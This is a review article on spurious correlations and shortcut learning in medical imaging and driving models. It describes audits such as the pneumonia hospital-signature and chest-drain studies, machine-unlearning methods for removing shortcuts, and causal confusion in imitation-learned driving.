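# Unlearning spurious correlations in medical imaging and driving models: evidence of harm, methods of correction and assurance before deployment

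## Shortcuts and machine unlearning: the background

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. Ordinary training rewards right answers regardless of which part of the picture produced them. If a cue tends to accompany a label, a classifier can score well by detecting the cue, but it will make mistakes wherever the two don't occur together. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. The cue is called the *spurious attribute*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on the spurious correlation instead of the evidence that matters for the task.

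*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Computer scientists first wanted it for deleting people's records. Some now hope to use it to remove shortcuts, since it might repair a finished model without training a new one.

The hope matters most in medicine and driving, where a model's mistake can injure a patient or a pedestrian who never chose to rely on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites cancer screening and autonomous vehicles as reasons to find out when such models fail. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) opens its case for unlearning with the same two fields.

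### How a shortcut survives testing

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why a good test score is weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test with the old layout can distinguish them. Ordinary testing has the same weakness, because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test pictures, so any correlation in the collection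 appears in both parts. The same problem occurs with photographs, where a classifier that recognises cows on grass may fail on a cow at the beach.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. If the task is to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by their appearance, water in the background is a spurious attribute. If the task is to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird becomes the spurious attribute. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Because the definition depends on the task, an automatic method cannot determine from the data alone which correlations to remove, and somebody who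 knows the task has to decide.

The survey divides spurious correlations by origin. *World-induced* correlations exist in reality. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water. *Sampling-induced* correlations come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature. Most of these are accidents, but some are deliberate. An attacker may plant one to corrupt a model, a company may plant one as a watermark, and researchers plant them to create test cases.

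Medical images contain both sorts of correlation. Doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the two appear together in practice, and even faithful sampling won't remove that link. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital had taken an X-ray, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. That link came from pooling hospitals with different patients, so better sampling can remove it.

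Training minimises average error, and any rule that lowers the error will do, so a model may rely on the cue rather than the real evidence even when the image contains both. *Navigating Shortcuts* collects several explanations for this. One is that the cue is often easier to learn. Another is that it may be less noisy than the relevant features, which would make it the better predictor on the training data.

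### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset that is now the field's usual small example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, planting a correlation to imitate a natural one. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, list the number of training images for each of the four combinations of bird type and background.

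| Group | Training images | Share | Kind of case | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | aligned | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | conflicting | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | conflicting | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | aligned | right |

The shortcut gives the right answer in *aligned* cases and the wrong answer in *conflicting* cases. A model that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues showed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water in the test images, so the same model would be right on half of them and on none of the conflicting ones.

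An average over the training mix hides this failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*. They compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and attribute and take the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all pairs (label, attribute) of accuracy(label, attribute)

Ordinary training does badly on it, though results vary widely. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% accuracy in the worst group. With a much heavier penalty on large weights, the average was 95.7% and the worst group 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, they were 93.8% and 6.7%. Lu and Ji, using the same type of network, report 11.8% for ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

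Given that spread, a claimed gain in worst-group accuracy means little without the training settings behind the starting figure. Lu and Ji's reference model, which they retrained on group-balanced data, reached 50.3%, a large gain on their baseline of 11.8% but still worse than the 60.0% of the plainly trained model from 2019.

The 60.0% model also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones. Good results on rare training cases are therefore not evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

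Waterbirds is an easy case in one respect, because its spurious attribute has only two values, is visible to anyone and is labelled for every image. A hospital archive has no labels for spurious cues that nobody has thought of yet.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Worst-group accuracy describes only the weakest group. Studies of unlearning also use two measures from fairness research that compare groups. *Demographic parity* holds when the model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group. *Equalized odds* holds when both the true-positive rate (the share of real cases that the model flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people that it flags) are the same in every group. The groups may be men and women or, as in one experiment by Aylapuram and colleagues, birds photographed from near and from far.

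In an invented example, two scanners each image 100 patients. Fifty of scanner A's patients have the disease, compared with 20 of scanner B's.

| Model and scanner | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, scanner A | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Model 1, scanner B | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% | 80% | 30% |
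| Model 2, scanner A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 80% | 10% |
| Model 2, scanner B | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% | 80% | 10% |

Model 1 satisfies demographic parity but sends 24 healthy people on scanner B for needless treatment or tests. Model 2 satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. If a share *p* of a group is sick, the model flags a share *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR of the group, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If two groups differ in *p* but have the same TPR and FPR, their flagged shares are equal only when TPR equals FPR, which makes the model no better than chance. So where a disease is more common in one group, a better parity score may indicate a worse model. Equalized odds is more informative than demographic parity about a shortcut, because a shortcut shows up as errors.

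### Deleting data from a trained model

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They were concerned with both privacy and security. For example, if an attacker slips false records into the data used to train an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual activity, its owner needs to remove their effect. The subject had gained some urgency in 2014, when the European Union's top court affirmed a "right to be forgotten". Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* reports that Google removed more than 170,000 links that October to comply. A trained network has no single entry to delete, as a search index does, because each record has slightly changed a great many weights.

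The *forget set* is the training data whose influence on the model should be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest. *Exact unlearning* means retraining from scratch on the retain set, or following a procedure that gives an equivalent result. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed such a procedure, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They divide the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. Within a shard, they add the data slice by slice and save the model before each addition. Since each record influences only one model, the developer can remove a record's influence by retraining that model without it, starting from the last state saved before the record was added. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes SISA as exact. The developer can use it only if the model was trained this way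 from the start.

*Approximate unlearning* starts from the finished model and applies a cheaper update that should land close to what retraining would have produced. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition of "close". Training involves chance, so retraining and unlearning each produce a spread of possible models. For every set *R* of possible models, the definition requires that

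Pr[retrained model in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in *R*] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ at zero, the spreads are identical.

A model can meet this standard and still classify the forget set correctly. A model that was never trained on a particular photograph of a gull may still recognise the gull, because it was trained on photographs of other gulls. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

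### Aiming unlearning at a shortcut

*Bias-aware unlearning* turns these tools on a spurious correlation. Aylapuram and colleagues treat an image as a sum, *x* = *s* + *b*, where *s* is the content that bears on the label and *b* is whatever merely accompanies it. A biased model is one whose output changes far more with *b* than with *s*. To correct it, they look for a biased subset *B* of the training data *D* and then update the model's parameters to new values θ₁ such that

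f(x; θ₁) ≈ f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ = arg min L(θ; D ∖ B)

Here f is the model's output, L is the training loss, and D ∖ B is the data without the biased subset B. The corrected model should approximate one trained without B.

A shortcut is a matter of how the model's output depends on *b*, whereas unlearning is defined by which examples the training set contained. Sometimes this difference doesn't matter. In one experiment, Aylapuram and colleagues stamped a red patch on half the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used all the stamped birds as the forget set. The patch appears in no other training pictures, so deleting these also removes the correlation.

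The biased subset is harder to identify in Waterbirds. Deleting all 4,555 aligned images leaves 240 in which the correlation is perfectly reversed, so that every bird on land is a waterbird. Deleting those 240 conflicting images instead makes the original correlation perfect. To show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, a developer can keep at most 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each background, or 480 images in total, which means deleting 90% of the data. If the aim is only to make the background uninformative, the developer can delete less. Keeping just three of the 1,057 waterbirds on water comes very close, but leaves only 59 waterbirds to learn from.

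A shortcut is a relation spread over many examples. No single picture of a duck on a lake is biased, and each one also shows what a duck looks like. Success at deleting examples does not imply success at removing the relation between background and label, or vice versa.

Triantafillou and colleagues make this distinction for unlearning in general. They use *untraining* for reversing the effect of particular examples, and *unlearning* for removing a whole behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. Unlearning aims for a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including examples the developer has not found. If the forget set holds 100 ordinary images of ducks on lakes, perfect untraining changes almost nothing, because the other 957 images of waterbirds on water contain the same correlation. The paper cites experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining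 failed catastrophically when the developer had identified only part of the corruption.

Even the broader definition may not cover shortcuts. They say it applies only where removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a sensible model to compare with, and that edge detection fails this condition because so many different examples contribute to it. A red patch meets the condition, but a model's reliance on the background seems closer to edge detection. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that deleting even a tiny fraction of the data can change which features a retrained model learns, so retraining is not a fixed point of comparison either.

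Some recent work therefore targets the spurious correlation itself instead of trying to find the training examples responsible for it. Lu and Ji adapt existing unlearning methods so that the update makes the spurious attribute harder to predict from the model's internal features within each class, while preserving performance on the task. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about pictures. In one variant, the retain set consists of views that show only the object and the forget set consists of views that show only the background, so the update lowers the model's confidence when only the background is visible. Neither approach needs a biased subset of the original training data, but someone must already have identified the spurious cue.

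## Audits of medical imaging models

The best-known audits of medical imaging models are retrospective. Researchers run a finished model, or one they have built using a published method, on images that hospitals have already collected. The model's outputs do not affect any patient's care, so these audits can show that a model relies on a shortcut but not how many people it has harmed.

Most of these audits report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

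### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues audited the X-ray classifier that combined a patient's hospital with that hospital's pneumonia rate. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient care network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

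A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. It reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it ranked patients much better in the combined group than within either hospital.

This is possible because AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and in the pooled data most sick patients came from Mount Sinai and most healthy ones from the NIH. By the paper's counts, about 73% of the sick-healthy pairs match a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861.

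They then deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. All five training cohorts had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
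| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on images from its training hospitals when the hospital more strongly predicted the disease, while its score in Indiana fell. The fall is less certain than the rise, since Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09 either way. Still, this pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had many causes.

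A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, so removing the metal token that technicians place on the patient would not have solved the problem. Training and testing at a single hospital would not have solved it either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

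Of the three models trained on the natural data, the pooled model scored best in Indiana, ahead of the Mount Sinai model (0.756) and the NIH model (0.725), though the differences are well within the uncertainty. The audit therefore shows that pooling hospitals can make the internal score useless as a guide to performance elsewhere, but not that it makes a model worse. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist's report only raised it as a possibility, so a model that learned to recognise Mount Sinai's images was also learning how they were labelled.

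### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

In 2020, researchers rushing to build COVID-19 detectors often took their positive and negative images from different sources. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, notes that most published models used negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A model could distinguish these from X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients by recognising a child's chest.

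DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 X-ray detectors to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

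The drop could have had causes other than a shortcut, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, which made excess complexity an unlikely cause. The drop might also have occurred because images chosen for publication show unusually obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But it remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also trained models on the Valencia data, in which both classes came from one region and were published by one research team, and those models also failed on outside images.

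In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) later compared two models trained on collections of similar size. The model trained on COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, scored an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The other was trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. This model scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on outside images. A developer who looked only at the internal scores would have chosen the model that performed worse on outside images.

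### When the new hospital shares the shortcut

External testing revealed that these models relied on a cue because the cue was correlated with the disease in the training data but not at the new hospital. It does not reveal this reliance when the correlation holds in both places. For example, a model that uses only a cue that agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of patients will be right 90% of the time, both at the hospital where it was trained and at any other hospital where the cue is equally reliable.

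Many spurious cues in medical images recur across hospitals. Zech and colleagues cite portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A model might give every portable image a higher pneumonia score, and that pattern could hold at other hospitals without giving doctors new information. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the beam had passed through the chest, in outside images as well as in their own. The link between patient positioning and COVID-19 also appeared in both of their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they did not measure how much each shared cue contributed to the half of performance that remained on outside images. But because shared cues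 can raise external scores, a good external score does not show that a model is free of spurious correlations.

### The chest drain

The chest drain is the best-known shortcut of this type. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors insert the drain to let this air out, so a drain on an X-ray is a good sign that the patient has a pneumothorax and that a doctor has already diagnosed it.

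*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit of a published type of model on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients who were already being treated.

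In an invented example, a hospital tests such a model on 1,000 patients.

| Patients (invented counts) | Number | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain in place | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No pneumothorax, drain in place | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 880 | 18 | 2% |

The model gives the right answer for 954 of the 1,000 patients and finds 84 of the 100 pneumothoraces, but 12 of the 16 it misses are in untreated patients. If the hospital moves the same model to the emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, it will find only 40 of every 100 pneumothoraces.

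The overall share of pneumothoraces found is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. Starting from the same counts, a developer could raise that share from 84% to 88% by getting the model to find all 80 patients with drains, without finding any more of the 20 untreated patients. If a correction instead weakened the shortcut, so that the model found 68 of the 80 patients with drains and 15 of the 20 without, the overall share would fall to 83%, but the number of untreated patients found would rise from 8 to 15.

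However, a gap between subgroups does not prove that the model relies on the drain. Some pneumothoraces go without a drain because they are small, and small ones are harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a similar gap for a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, and they attribute it to difficulty rather than a shortcut. Both causes probably contribute to the difference between 0.94 and 0.77. Although the cause makes no difference to a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, it matters to a developer who wants to remove a shortcut, because unlearning will not make a faint line on an X-ray easier to see.

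Subgroup tests also require someone to have recorded the subgroup. The NIH collection has labels for 14 chest conditions but none for drains, so a radiologist had to check the images for them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes recorded subgroups, such as patient demographics and scanning equipment, a condition for subgroup tests on microscope images too. Methods such as the one in *Beyond Metadata* (2026) try to find subgroups automatically when labels are missing.

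According to *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues showed the drain effect again in 2023. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, cite this effect as the classic case and tested a commercial chest X-ray product for similar gaps. Several of them worked for the company that sells it. The product judged whether tubes and catheters were in the right position with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.91, and between 0.79 and 1.00 in subgroups, with the lowest result for thin catheters inserted through the arm. It missed ten badly placed breathing tubes, all in patients who had a second device in the gullet or stomach. This is only weak evidence of a shortcut, since patients on a ventilator often have a feeding tube. Because the study covered the detection of tubes, it does not show whether the product finds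 a pneumothorax less reliably when there is no drain.

General-purpose models have a more basic problem with this task, which is poor accuracy. In 2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared chatbots that accept images with experienced intensive care doctors. On findings related to pneumothorax, the chatbots' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly) was 0.500, which is chance level. A model that performs at chance has no useful rule to audit. The study had few positive cases, however, and the researchers did not look for shortcuts.

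### Changing one thing in the image

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a particular cue by changing only that cue. DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the left or right side of an X-ray, between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the models' predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the cutting and pasting alone cannot explain the result. RoentMod, a later tool, extends this approach by editing chosen diseases into existing X-rays.

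A skin cancer network gave similar results with surgical ink, which doctors often use to mark suspicious moles before removing them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected the melanoma scores of a network already approved as a medical device for the European market. They used three sets of images, each of 130 melanocytic lesions (moles and melanomas). Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and significantly lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly classifies as harmless.

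A missing drain leads a model to overlook a patient who needs treatment, while ink on the skin leads it to flag a harmless mole, which may result in an unnecessary operation. Whether ink matters depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept its marked images on the grounds that every lesion in the study needed removal, so ink could not separate harmless lesions from dangerous ones. The paper notes that doctors might still be more likely to outline thicker melanomas, which would make the ink informative. Researchers have since used skin-lesion models to test correction methods.

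### Race: what a model encodes and what it uses

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* calls the accuracy astonishing and notes that nobody had known this was possible. The finding caused alarm because a diagnostic model might base its answers on race without anybody noticing. But a network trained to recognise race shows only that the images contain the information.

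A diagnostic model *encodes* race if somebody can predict race from the model's internal features. It *uses* race if its diagnosis would change when that information changed and everything else stayed the same. In a very simple model with two internal features, *z*₁ for signs of disease and *z*₂ for race, the output might be

score = w₁*z*₁ + w₂*z*₂

Anyone who inspects the features will find race in *z*₂ whatever the weights are. If w₂ is zero, the model encodes race but does not use it directly. Real networks are harder to interpret, because one feature can carry information about both race and disease, and disease may be more common in one group than in another.

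The other audits contain both kinds of evidence. Zech and colleagues showed that the hospital's signature was detectable by correctly identifying the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Their experiment with different pneumonia rates showed that the diagnostic models used that signature. It is much harder to show that a model uses race, because researchers can't swap a patient's race on an X-ray as they would swap a marker. They can instead vary how strongly an attribute is correlated with the disease in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested chest X-ray models for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. Across their three datasets, Müller and Berens found that the models' reliance on such shortcuts depended on the strength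 of the correlation in the training data.

Models may also use shortcuts to recognize race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tried to reproduce the result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. If so, removing "race" from such a model would remove information about several medical and social differences, some of which a doctor may want it to keep.

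### Covering up the evidence

In a masking test, the auditor blacks out the part of the image that contains the medical evidence. If the model can still detect the disease, it must be using some other cue. The auditor has to know where the disease should be visible but, unlike in a subgroup test, doesn't have to guess what the cue is.

Sourget and colleagues applied the method to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and to five conditions, including pneumonia and pneumothorax. They trained models on five versions of the images. One was complete, two had the lungs removed, and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one version followed the lungs' exact outline and the other used a rectangle, which hides the lung shape that a black area with the exact outline would still reveal.

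Models given only the area outside the rectangle still scored an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. The lowest score was for pneumonia, where a simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam scored 0.60. So the edges of the images held more information about the diagnosis than those three facts did.

That result concerns what the images contain. To find out what an ordinary model uses, the researchers took the models trained on complete images and tested them on masked ones. For all five conditions, these models did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs. For three of the conditions, their performance on the lung-only images was near or below chance.

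Some of these results can be explained without spurious correlations. A pair of lungs cut out along their outline is unlike anything in the training data. The heart lies between the lungs, and fluid gathers around them, so some of the real evidence is outside the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore gave masked images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images without lungs included 35 cases of disease, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. One reader is a small sample, and he lacked information that doctors normally have, but his result makes it unlikely that the models were using ordinary medical signs outside the mask.

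The team also tested the models on 22,004 complete images from the NIH collection. Models trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned the quirks of PadChest. But models trained on only the outlined lungs scored just 0.53 to 0.60. Removing everything outside the lungs did not produce a model that worked on another collection, so correction methods that only hide the background may fail in the same way.

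Masking can also miss a shortcut. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. As they should, the models did better with the disc than without it. Their AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 when a rectangle covered it. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0. The model was apparently relying on the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma, rather than the proportions inside it that doctors examine. Since disc size varies between populations, such a model could do worse for groups that are rare in its training data.

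### What heat maps can and cannot reveal

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. It's the quickest way to get an idea of what a model might be using, and it sometimes works well. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also laterality markers, arrows and the edges of the picture, which led the team to try swapping the markers. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides small patches of an image in many combinations and calculates each patch's share of the change in the output. They found that their model associated pacemakers with enlarged hearts. The model also used the heart itself, so a shortcut need not completely replace the medical evidence.

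The main weakness of heat maps is that they show which part of an image a model uses, but not what it measures there. The glaucoma model's heat map highlighted the optic disc, which would have reassured most doctors. Heat maps also can't localize a cue that is spread across the whole image, such as the slightly grainier texture of one scanner's images. When Sourget and colleagues applied SHAP to X-rays with the lungs removed, it highlighted areas near the edges where they could see no reason for the model's answer.

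To look more broadly, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The diagnostic models reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite label. Because the networks made all these changes at once, this test could not show which ones mattered, as the swaps had.

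### Cues that nobody can see

Zhang and colleagues developed a test for cues that affect the whole image. They split 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests at random and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. Because all the chests were healthy, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness. They then ran this "detective" on COVID-19 collections. If it could separate positive from negative patients, the collection contained the shortcut. It scored 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast on COVIDx, but between 0.45 and 0.56 on three collections curated by medical professionals. The test can be run before training a diagnostic model, but it detects only cues that a detective has been trained to recognize.

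Such traces are common in everyday photographs as well. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, general-purpose networks that turn an image into numbers for other programs to use. Photographs of different subjects tend to be taken with different cameras and settings. Pictures of football, for example, have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether encoders use these differences, they recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, and varied how strongly the settings correlated with the subject. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression interfered with the network's recognition of objects. When the correlation was strong, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on the original test images, the pattern Zech and colleagues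 found with hospitals. The networks also became better at identifying the make of the camera, although the experiment had not rewarded this.

Many medical imaging models, including those of Zech, DeGrave, Sourget and their colleagues, begin as networks trained on ImageNet. *Invisible Shortcuts* did not test medical models, but there is some evidence that this starting point affects them. Sourget and colleagues cite experiments by Juodelyte and colleagues on chest X-rays and CT scans, in which networks first trained on ImageNet performed about as well as networks first trained on medical images but were more affected by shortcuts.

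## Simulation and intervention tests of driving models

Researchers look for shortcuts in driving models by changing one input at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. A model fails if its output changes in response to something irrelevant, such as a parked car disappearing from a distant car park, or if its output stays the same after a change that matters, such as the cameras going blank.

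A driving system detects what is around the car, such as pedestrians and lane markings (*perception*), predicts where road users will go next (*forecasting*), and chooses the car's own path (*planning*). An *end-to-end planner* is a single model that learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path, although many also output detections and a map of the lanes.

Nearly all of the evidence below concerns planning and forecasting rather than perception. A planner can ignore a pedestrian even when the perception component has correctly detected them, and it cannot respond to anyone that component has missed. These experiments therefore do not show whether a detector overlooks wheelchair users or pedestrians in unusual places, misreads flashing emergency lights, or mistakes a roadside picture of a person for a real one.

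### Causal confusion

Most end-to-end planners learn by imitation. They train on recordings of an expert driver, learning to predict the driver's action from the sensor data at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger of this approach with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, a model can learn to brake in response to the light. Covering the dashboard forces the model to learn from the road.

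A wrong rule can score well on recorded driving. In an invented example, a driver brakes five times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time. The brake light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That is ten frames in all, so the rule agrees with the driver 99% of the time. But a car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light can't come on until the car has braked.

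Causal confusion differs from the shortcuts in diagnostic models because a driving model's actions determine what its sensors record next, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't alter the next X-ray. The link between light and braking held in the recordings because a human was driving, and it stops holding as soon as the model takes over. In the paper's notation, imitation estimates p(*A* | *X*), the probability of the expert's action *A* given the observation *X*. A safe driving model needs p(*A* | do(*X*)), the probability of that action if somebody set *X* by hand. For example, switching the dashboard light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

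The brake light is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their tests on simpler tasks, including video games. They printed the player's previous move as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, a network trained on the marked screens predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than one trained on plain screens, but scored worse when playing the game.

Wang and colleagues compared two driving models in the simulated streets of the game GTA V. The model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one that didn't. But when the two models drove, the one with the history covered a little over half the distance of the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the shorter distance and the greater number of human interventions also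 indicate that the model with the history drove worse.

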